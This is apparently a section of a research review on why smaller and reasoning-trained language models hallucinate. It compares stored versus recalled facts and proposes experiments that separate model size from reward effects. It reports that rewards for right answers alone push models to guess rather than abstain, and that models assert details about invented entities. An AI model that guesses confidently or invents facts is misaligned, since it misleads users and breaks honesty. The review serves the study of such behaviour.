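Most of these models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so most of the experiments can't show whether small and large models respond differently to a reward. The clearest results come from Wei, Yang and colleagues, who applied their three-valued reward to three sizes of Qwen2.5. The Qwen2.5 models could consult retrieved documents, and the figures are for CRAG.

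| Model | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.1% → 38.1% | 45.4% → 16.2% | 0.83 → 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% | 0.75 → 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.2% → 58.2% | 27.1% → 18.2% | 0.62 → 0.44 |

Before this training, the smaller models guessed more. Afterwards they guessed less, and all three models gave wrong answers about equally often. But guessing less lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 7 points, while the larger models lost none. This would be expected if a small model is worse at telling which of its answers are right.

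Results in the other studies are mixed. Song and colleagues' 1.5B model was the hardest to teach, but it was also their only model specialized in mathematics. Chen and colleagues' 4B model improved less than their 8B, but they also penalized the 4B more heavily for moving away from its original behaviour.

Yin and colleagues compared released models tuned to follow instructions with ones tuned to reason. With no tool available, the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B hallucinated 29.4% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the instruction-following version. For the 235B model, the rates were 6.1% and 3.7%. But with an irrelevant tool, the reasoning version's rate was higher by about the same amount at both sizes (8.1 and 7.4 points). Alibaba may also have trained the two sizes differently.

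None of these teams rewarded a small and a large model for right answers alone and then measured how often each guessed about rare facts. Wei, Yang and colleagues had the reward and the questions for such a test, but they report results with the two-valued reward only for the 7B and 8B models.

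## Experiments that measure or control what a model knows

A model can get a question wrong because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but couldn't recall it. The size explanation assumes the first. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two, because both lower accuracy. Several teams have therefore measured what models store separately from what they answer, or have chosen the facts the models are trained on.

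### Testing for a stored fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Research and the Technion, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To find out whether a model had stored this, the researchers gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it complete the sentence. In a second version, they gave it the same text followed by a direct question about the bassist. They switched thinking off for both, since a model that thinks might work out a fact it hadn't stored.

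Each model responded eight times to each prompt. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to either prompt were correct. They counted it as known only if the model passed the same threshold on four questions without the article text. Two of these questions asked for the bassist's name in different wordings, and the other two gave his name and asked for the band. The models answered all four with and without thinking.

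GPT-5 had stored 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having stored them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%. With thinking, these shares fell to 12% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. It also made their right answers more consistent over the eight attempts, which wouldn't happen if thinking just produced a wider variety of guesses. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored.

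The definitions account for part of the gap between stored and known. A fact counts as stored after one success, but as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts without thinking when the question ran in the same direction as the article, but only 65% when it had to succeed in both directions. SimpleQA asks about each fact in one direction, so failed recall probably lowers accuracy less there. The facts in this study are also relatively prominent, since they come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. A model could have stored 95% of them and a much smaller share of the facts in PersonQA.

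### What the smaller models lacked

The table shows how Calderon and colleagues classified the facts for two pairs of OpenAI models and for Google's Gemma 3 family, whose sizes are public. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Not stored | Stored but never recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly | Direct recall as a share of stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
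| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 65% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0% | 19.0% | 20.3% | 43.5% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.9% | 28.1% | 14.6% | 41.1% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6% |

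The rows add up to slightly less than 100% because models sometimes failed the storage test but still answered correctly with thinking. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 have no trained thinking mode, so the team prompted them to reason step by step.

Facts that a model has not stored are a much bigger problem for the small models. Even with thinking, GPT-5 mini failed on 33% of the facts, compared with 16% for GPT-5. Of the 17-point difference, 10 points are facts that only the larger model had stored, and 7 are additional failures of recall. The split is nearly the same for the GPT-4.1 pair, with 11 points from storage and 8 or 9 from recall. So if "size" means room to store facts, it explains somewhat more than half of the small models' disadvantage on these facts.

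Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily improve its recall. They cite Gemma 3, where the share of facts stored but never recalled rises from 13% at 1B to 32% at 27B. But the 1B model had stored so little that there were few facts it could fail to recall. As a share of stored facts, direct recall rises with size in all three families, from 6% to 47% in Gemma. Small models seem to be worse at both storing and recalling facts.

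In most of the models, rarity also affects recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It directly recalled 63% of the stored facts in the first group and 85% in the second. Ten of the 13 models, including GPT-5 mini, had a small gap in storage and a larger one in recall. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models. For models of that size, the traditional explanation that rare facts are not stored still seems broadly right.

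All this makes accuracy a poor measure of capacity. GPT-4.1 knew 66% of the facts without thinking, and GPT-5 mini knew 67% with it. A test that reported only accuracy would make the two look equally knowledgeable, although GPT-4.1 had stored 96% of the facts and GPT-5 mini 83%. (The 67% is slightly generous, because it counts facts that GPT-5 mini knew in either mode.)

### How thinking raises accuracy at a fixed size

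Thinking can therefore raise C without adding parameters or facts. Researchers at Google and the Technion investigated how in *Thinking to Recall*. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think" repeated to the same length. On the verified version of SimpleQA, accuracy was 20.6% with reasoning off and 26.2% with this filler. On another set of simple factual questions, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

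The filler contains no information, so the gain must come from the extra computation the model performs while processing it. More filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA, and beyond that it hurt. Real reasoning worked better than any amount of filler, apparently because it brings up related facts. When the team extracted those facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with reasoning off, they recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

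Training can also improve this kind of recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't, by default, use their reasoning to recall facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can teach them to do it better. Calderon and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting made the Gemma models from 4B upwards more likely to get at least one of eight attempts right, but less likely to be right consistently. Models trained to think improved on both. This difference suggests that training matters, though Calderon and colleagues call the pattern only suggestive because the model families differ in many other ways.

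If trained thinking does improve recall, it could explain the accuracy gains that Yao and colleagues found after full reasoning training, even if the models gained no new knowledge. In that case, a small reasoning model's accuracy can also overstate how much knowledge it stores.

More thinking can also change how often a model answers. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested models' knowledge of 500 people, places and other entities by having them list statements about each one. At low reasoning effort, Anthropic's Opus returned an empty list for 90 entities and averaged 11 statements per entity. At high effort, it returned 15 empty lists and averaged 23 statements. Effort made little difference to the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rise in accuracy with more thinking could therefore reflect less abstention as well as better recall.

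### Right answers inside wrong ones

Calderon and colleagues inferred which facts models had stored from what the models wrote. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined models' internals. They gave 500 short factual questions to each of 13 non-reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces an intermediate state. When a model ultimately ranked another token above the first token of the right answer, Ruscio and Thompson tried to decode the right token from the states of the middle layers. They called a failure "readable" if the right token scored higher there than the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. For a question about a birthplace, those answers would be other people's birthplaces.

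In the eight main models, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters, three decoding methods found the right token in 23–42%, 33–43% and 27–31% of failures. The third method relies on a trained decoder, and a control version trained on random labels succeeded in 10–15%. All three methods agreed on only 10–16% of failures. So a noticeable minority of wrong answers come with some trace of the right one, but how many depends on the method.

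Model size made little difference to how often the simplest method found the right token. In five Qwen3 base models, it did so in 28% of failures at 0.6B, 29% at 1.7B and 4B, 27% at 8B and 33% at 14B.

A readable first token is weaker evidence that a model has stored a fact than a pass on Calderon and colleagues' storage test. A model that has stored only a person's Portuguese nationality might favor "Lisbon" over seven other birthplaces. Ruscio and Thompson don't treat readability as proof of knowledge either.

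Their experiments with prompt formats are more convincing. For each of the eight main models, they found between 18 and 45 questions that the model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, though only the layout and the instruction line differed. They then copied the model's internal state from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers. This restored the right first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the copied state came from a different question. Where it worked, the model had the fact, or at least the start of it, and a trivial change in format determined whether it gave the right answer.

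Another of their results is easy to misread. Ruscio and Thompson strengthened the signal for the right answer at the final step until it matched the typical level in successful answers. The eight main models then chose the right first token in 83–92% of failures. But the researchers had to know the answer to make this edit, so it doesn't show that the models knew it. Failures with a readable answer were no easier to repair than the others, and only 31–38% of the edited responses ended up fully correct. (An earlier version of the paper divided models into those that respond to the edit and those that don't. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew that claim after finding that their code had applied a normalization step twice.)

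### Adding facts to a limited memory

*The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) trained models on invented facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li did. It gave each randomly generated name a random digit from 0 to 9 and trained models on sentences that linked the two. Training changed only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added parameters, and left the original parameters frozen. An adapter's size is proportional to its rank, so one of rank 64 has 16 times as many parameters as one of rank 4.

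Their theory separates facts that a model never saw from facts that it saw but had too little memory to keep. Suppose there are N possible questions with K possible answers each, and the model has seen M of the facts and has B bits in which to store them. Its error rate over all the questions is then at least

(M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

Here δ(r) is the lowest error rate achievable with r bits per fact. The first term covers facts the model saw, and the second covers unseen facts, where a guess is right one time in K. Storing one of ten digits perfectly takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A model with 160 bits to store 50 facts has 3.2 bits per fact, and its error rate on them can be as low as 1%. If it has to store 500 facts in the same space, the error rate is at least 65%.

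The next table gives Qwen3-8B's error rate on facts it had trained on. Guessing at random would give 90%.

| Facts in training | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Errors rise steeply once the number of facts passes a limit, and a larger adapter raises that limit. The size explanation predicts this, and the experimenters controlled both the facts and the adapter's size.

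Wang and colleagues warn that their memory budget is "not a direct parameter-count law" and that rank is only a stand-in for it. A rough calculation supports the warning. The digits for all 28,672 names amount to about 95,000 bits, while the rank-4 adapter has about 3 million parameters, judging by Qwen3-8B's published dimensions. The adapter therefore had to store only about 0.03 bits per parameter, far below the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, so it probably hadn't reached its storage limit. Each fact appeared only 20 times in training, and a larger adapter may learn more from so few repetitions.

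With 8,192 facts and rank-16 adapters, the error rate was 38% for Qwen3-8B, 29% for Qwen3-32B and 33% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. These differences are weak evidence about the effect of size, because an adapter of a given rank has more parameters in a larger model. They provide almost no evidence about reasoning training, because the distilled model comes from an older Qwen series and had a lower learning rate.

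The distilled model gives a clear example of failed recall. After training on 2,048 facts, it got 5% wrong when the question was direct, 20% when Wang and colleagues paraphrased it, and 24% when they reworded the relation between name and digit. It had evidently learned most of the facts it missed on the reworded questions. Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of wording in any of their 13 models. The results probably differ because a real fact appears in many different sentences on the web, whereas each of Wang and colleagues' invented facts appeared in only two.

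These experiments don't measure guessing, because the model had to answer with a digit and any other response counted as wrong.

### Asking about things that do not exist

In PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen took the opposite approach and asked about invented names, so there was no fact to store or recall. Anything a model asserts about such a name comes from its tendency to answer. The averages for these models don't show the large difference between questions that ask whether the thing exists and questions that assume it does and ask, for example, where it happened. The table gives the share of responses about invented events, works and other entities in which the model didn't abstain.

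| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked where it is or took place |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 12% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 5% | 80% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 36% |

The most striking case is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which hardly ever accepted that invented things were real when asked directly, yet gave a location for four out of five of them. Some of this gap may arise because asking whether an event is real invites doubt. Even so, the model could usually doubt invented things, but it mostly didn't when the question assumed they were real. This is a failure to abstain, which storing more facts or recalling them better wouldn't fix.

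The larger Qwen3 and Llama models showed a milder form of the same pattern. They were about as good as the smaller models in their families at denying that a thing existed, but much more likely to give it a location. Among Google's models, which do have reasoning training, the cheaper Flash averaged 33% over all four types of question about entities and Pro averaged 32%. These results show no sign that being small makes a model guess more.

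The effect of reasoning is less clear, because Jung and Gonen had no pairs of models from before and after reasoning training. They found that gpt-oss-20b abstained more at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one, but this finding is also doubtful because they counted only responses that reached a final answer. At the medium setting, the model ran out of space on 40–52% of the questions that took an entity's existence for granted, so we don't know whether it would have abstained on those.

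The invented names are imperfect substitutes for unknown facts. Human raters judged the invented entities less specific than rare real ones, and a name such as "Delta Air train crash" could plausibly refer to something real. Counting abstentions also misses some false statements. Jung and Gonen found that 17% of a sample of 64 abstaining responses still contained a false claim about something related.

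*Beyond Questions* included 100 nonexistent entities in its test and found that the number of false statements depends on both how many of these entities a model describes and how many statements it produces about each. Llama 4 Scout produced 617 statements about 91 of the entities, DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 about 43, and GPT-5.4 produced 213 about 22.

### Absence, failed recall and guessing

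These experiments make it possible to split the questions that a model can't answer into two groups. Let A be the share for which it never stored the fact, and R the share for which it stored the fact but can't recall it. Leaving lucky guesses aside,

1 − C = A + R

W = A × g_A + R × g_R

where g_A and g_R are the guessing rates for the two groups. They may well differ, since a half-remembered answer could tempt a model more than a complete blank.

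On Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia facts, GPT-5 mini with thinking on had not stored 14% of the facts (A = 0.14) and could not recall another 19% that it had stored (R = 0.19). If it answered every question, it would be wrong about 33 facts in every 100. Giving it the missing facts would prevent at most 14 of these errors, and perfect recall of the facts it had stored would prevent 19. Declining to answer whenever it had not stored or could not recall the fact would prevent all 33 without new knowledge.

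No one has measured all four quantities for the same model. Calderon and colleagues asked for answers only and left abstentions out of their scores, so their results give A and R but not the guessing rates. PhantomBench comes closest to measuring g_A alone, but it uses names instead of facts.

For o4-mini, even A and R are unknown. The most closely related model with published figures is GPT-5 mini, and absent facts caused about 60% of the gap between it and GPT-5. If the same proportion held for o4-mini and o3, absent facts would account for about 14 of the 23 points between their PersonQA accuracies, and failed recall for the other 9. This estimate is rough because PersonQA may well ask about rarer facts than those in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, in which case absent facts would probably account for more of the gap.

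## Which comparisons could separate the two causes

None of the experiments so far varied both model size and reward and counted right, wrong and declined answers about rare facts. Doing so properly would take six models. A team would pretrain a small model and a large one on the same text, then make three copies of each. The first copy would get ordinary instruction training. The second would get reasoning training with the standard reward, which doesn't penalize wrong answers. The third would get the same reasoning training on the same problems, but with a penalty for wrong answers.

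The table uses made-up round numbers to show what different explanations predict. The large model gets half of the test questions right and the small one a fifth. After ordinary training, the large model guesses on 30% of the questions it misses. Each of the last three columns gives the guessing rate g, then the wrong-answer rate W.

| Model | C | Small models only know less | Small models also notice their ignorance less | Unpenalized reasoning training rewards guessing |
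|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary training | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.15 | 0.3, 0.15 | 0.3, 0.15 |
| Large, reasoning, no penalty | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.15 | 0.3, 0.15 | 0.9, 0.45 |
| Large, reasoning, penalty | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.15 | 0.3, 0.15 | 0.3, 0.15 |
| Small, ordinary training | 0.2 | 0.3, 0.24 | 0.6, 0.48 | 0.3, 0.24 |
| Small, reasoning, no penalty | 0.2 | 0.3, 0.24 | 0.6, 0.48 | 0.9, 0.72 |
| Small, reasoning, penalty | 0.2 | 0.3, 0.24 | 0.6, 0.48 | 0.3, 0.24 |

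C is the same under every explanation because nobody disputes that small models know less, though in practice it would change a little with training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found that rewarding only right answers raised the accuracy of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by 2.4 to 5.9 points.

The explanation that small models only know less and the reward explanation lead to the same predictions in four of the six rows. The predictions differ only for the two models with unpenalized reasoning training, so a study that leaves out those models can't test the reward explanation.

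Wei, Yang and colleagues already showed that a penalty lowers guessing. Here, the penalized models would help test whether the reward raised it in the first place. If g rose after both kinds of reasoning training, the cause would have to be something other than the missing penalty, such as a tendency to write a long chain of thought that ends in an answer.

### Nine points or twenty-seven

Suppose the reward explanation is right and a researcher tests only reasoning models trained without a penalty for wrong answers. Accuracy falls from 0.5 in the large model to 0.2 in the small one, and wrong answers rise from 45% to 72%. The researcher would conclude that shrinking the model raises hallucination by 27 points. After ordinary training, the same loss of knowledge would raise wrong answers from 15% to 24%, or only 9 points.

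The small model lacks 30 more answers per hundred than the large one at either value of g. At g = 0.9 it answers 27 of those 30 questions falsely, and at g = 0.3 it answers 9 falsely and declines the rest. Testing only reasoning models would therefore attribute to size 18 points that a different reward would remove. Testing only small models would exaggerate the effect of reasoning training, because training without a penalty for wrong answers adds 48 points to the small model's rate of wrong answers and 30 to the large one's. Reporting C and g for every model avoids both mistakes.

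Chance has little effect on scores from a test as long as SimpleQA. A score of 50% on 4,326 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,326), or about 0.8 points. The difference between the 27 points and the 9 points combines four scores, so its standard error is larger, about 1.3 points. The guessing rate, g, is slightly less precise than a single score because it uses only the missed questions. With 2,163 missed questions, a g of 0.3 has a standard error of about 1 point.

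More questions don't help with variation between training runs, though, so each of the six models should ideally be trained two or three times.

SimpleQA is a poor choice for comparing open models of moderate size. Yao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters got only 5 to 10% of it right. A 5-point difference in the share of correct answers (C) can't change the share of wrong answers (W) by more than 5 points, whatever the guessing rate. Model size can make a larger difference on easier sets such as PopQA and TriviaQA.

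### Cheaper comparisons

The simplest substitute is to compare one small model with and without reasoning training. Size and pretraining stay fixed, so a rise in g would support the reasoning explanation. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of everything else in reasoning training, and it doesn't show whether a large model would change as much.

The control should be a copy of the model with ordinary instruction training, rather than the base model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked confident errors through the stages of Tülu 3 and found that they rose from 63 to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good responses, and before any reinforcement learning. A comparison with the base model would include that rise in the apparent effect of reasoning training.

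Comparing reasoning models of equal size trained with different rewards is the best way to test the effect of the reward, but it does not test the effect of size. Wei, Yang and colleagues ran this comparison, and Zhang and colleagues trained more models with the same three rewards for abstaining (−0.5, 0 and +0.5). In eight of nine combinations of model and test, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across the rewards. Wei, Yang and colleagues saw a larger effect when Llama could consult documents, but small changes in the reward may not reliably change how often a model abstains, so it is safer to compare very different rewards than several similar ones.

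A penalty can also make models stop answering questions they could get right. In all three runs in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), models almost entirely stopped answering a large group of questions within ten training steps, but still got about 95% of them right when made to answer. Judged by C alone, such a model would seem to have forgotten nearly everything.

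Comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe shows how much knowledge is lost as models shrink. The effect of that loss on W depends on the recipe's guessing rate, so it is specific to that recipe. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are a good example, although the smaller one also had much less training.

All the models in the series must come from one developer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks models to describe real entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave accurate descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, so their guessing rates work out to 0.49 and 0.96. The two models are nearly the same size and neither is a reasoning model, so differences between developers can produce a gap as large as the one under investigation.

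Comparing checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run holds even more constant. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, used such checkpoints to track individual false statements. They trained six models on factual questions with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer, then collected false statements from chains of thought that had reached the right answer and so been rewarded.

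In later multiple-choice tests, the models picked these false statements 4.83 percentage points more often than before. For false statements from questions left out of the training, the rise was only 0.17 points. When "none of the above" was the correct choice, the models picked it 7.23 points less often after the false statement had been rewarded. The models learned false statements roughly equally well whether or not the reasoning later retracted them.

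This is another way reasoning training can cause hallucination, and penalizing wrong final answers might not prevent it, because the final answers here were right. In the six-model experiment, g could therefore rise after both kinds of reasoning training. The effect doesn't seem specific to small models, since the rise on TriviaQA was between 3.2 and 3.8 points for Qwen3 models from 4 to 30 billion parameters. That rise is small compared with the differences in guessing between deployed models, and picking a false option from a list isn't the same as volunteering it.

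A single training run is limited because it covers only one model size and usually starts from a model that has already been through several stages of training. On TriviaQA, Atmakuru and Goyal started from finished models, so any loss of abstention in earlier training had already happened.

Comparing a distilled model with one trained by reinforcement learning could help show whether guessing comes from imitation or from reward. Yao and colleagues' study comes close to this comparison with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which both start from Qwen2.5-32B. The distilled model was more accurate on both of their tests, but without the shares of wrong answers, we can't calculate g.

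Even with those shares, the result would be hard to interpret, because the distilled model may have copied behavior that R1 learned from its rewards. A better experiment would distill the same small model from two teachers, one trained with a penalty and one without. If the student of the penalized teacher guessed less, the teacher's reward would have affected the student through imitation alone.

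### What to measure

Each model should answer the same questions twice, first with permission to say "I don't know" and then with an instruction to give a best guess. Suppose the small model gets 20 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 56 when it is allowed to decline. If it gets 30 right when it has to answer, it had declined 10 questions that it could get right. If training that doesn't penalize wrong answers later raises the first score from 20 to 30 and leaves the second at 30, the model has started to decline less often but can't get any more questions right than before.

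In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure. They converted SimpleQA questions to multiple choice, first offering four answers and then adding a fifth option for abstaining. A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. When they altered the internal state of Gemma 3 27B to raise its confidence, the model abstained less.

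If a model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold, training could raise g in two ways. It might inflate the model's confidence, or it might lower the threshold. A lowered threshold should be easier to fix, because the model's confidence would still help separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

With four answer options, a model has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, so open questions measure knowledge better. The prompt also included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had a correct answer. Even with this warning, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions. All six models would need identically worded prompts.

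A low g doesn't show that a model abstains on the right questions, since declining at random lowers it too. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but the second might be just as reliable if it gave only its most confident 5%. They therefore compare models at the same answer rate and split the change in errors into parts:

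errors after = errors before − (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) − wrong answers withheld

They applied this to models trained with Wei, Yang and colleagues' penalty, and found that 84.3% of the answers these models withheld would have been wrong. An external filter that withheld the untrained models' answers when they varied between attempts did about as well, at 84.6%. The trained models still made fewer errors, but mainly because they answered better. Fewer wrong answers after training with the penalty therefore don't prove that a model has become better at detecting when it is likely to be wrong.

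A single best guess is a noisy measure of knowledge, but a model given many guesses can be right by chance. Wei, Yang and colleagues sampled 256 responses per question and treated a question as beyond the model only if none was right. A model guessing birthdays at random would get the correct date at least once in 256 tries about half the time. Calderon and colleagues require more than half of the responses to be right, which is much safer.

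Grouping the questions by how often each fact occurs in the training text would test the size explanation more directly. If the small model has too little capacity to store all the facts, the accuracy gap between the small and large models should be widest for rare facts and narrow for common ones. A reward for guessing should raise g in every group. If a test as long as SimpleQA were split into five equal groups, a score of 50% in one group would have a standard error of 1.7 points.

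Jung and Gonen made such counts for names, calling a name common if it appeared at least 500 times and rare if it appeared no more than 15 times. This experiment should count how often the name appears together with the answer, because a person can appear in 500 documents that never mention their birth date.

On questions about invented entities, C is 0 and W equals g. If size matters only because small models know fewer facts, the small and large models should invent answers equally often. The test also needs questions about well-known real entities, to identify a model that declines every question.

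### Open models suited to the test

The best starting point is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released with their training text and checkpoints from every stage. The Think models write long chains of thought, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training (which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses), then reinforcement learning.

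The table gives the percentage of PopQA questions that each model answered correctly after each stage.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Instruct 32B | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Think 7B | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Think 32B | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |

Reinforcement learning lowered accuracy in all four lines, by 1.0 to 6.6 points. When the team later extended the 32B Think model's run from 750 steps to 2,300, its PopQA score fell another point, to 30.9, while its 2025 AIME score rose from 72.5 to 78.1. Repeat tests of the same model typically varied by less than 0.2 points, so testing noise is unlikely to explain the drops.

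These figures supply C but not W or g, so the models may have recalled less, guessed wrong more often or declined more. The SimpleQA scores of around 80% for the Instruct models don't help, because those models could search the web. Anyone with enough computing power to run the checkpoints could find out which of these happened without training anything.

The Think models roughly fill the two places for reasoning training without a penalty, though their reinforcement learning also covered general chat, where answers have no automatic check. The Instruct models fit ordinary training less well. Ettinger and colleagues started them from the fine-tuned Think model because this improved their scores, so the Instruct models had learned from long reasoning before they learned to answer directly. Training the base models on the public Instruct data would provide a clean control. No models fill the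 two places for penalized training.

The 7B models also include RL-Zero, a set made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with separate versions for mathematics, code and other tasks. The mathematics version could show whether guessing learned in mathematics training carries over to factual questions. It may show little, however, because a base model that rarely answers "I don't know" leaves little room for training to reduce abstention.

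The older OLMo 2 series is better for comparing model sizes under ordinary training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models at 7B, 13B and 32B with public training text, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) also lists a 1B version and checkpoints for each stage. These models had no training in long reasoning. Their last stage uses verifiable rewards, but researchers can use the checkpoint before it. The four sizes can be compared with each other, but they are not a control for Olmo 3, which was trained on different text.

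Qwen3 covers more sizes but fits the design less well. Alibaba hasn't released its training text, so nobody outside the company can count how often a fact appears in it, and Ettinger and colleagues note that the 32B model has no public base version. Size and training method also change together, because Alibaba distilled only the smaller models. *Represented but misread* (2026) used a model from a newer family, Apertus 1.5 8B, which has known training data and public checkpoints from the base model through four later stages. Testing Apertus could show whether a result from Olmo holds for another developer's model, but only at one size.

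Filling the gaps in Olmo 3 would cost much less than starting from scratch. Developing the 32B Think model took about 56 days on up to 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining took 47 of those days. The other nine, which included repeated trial runs, would cost at most about $440,000 at the same rate.
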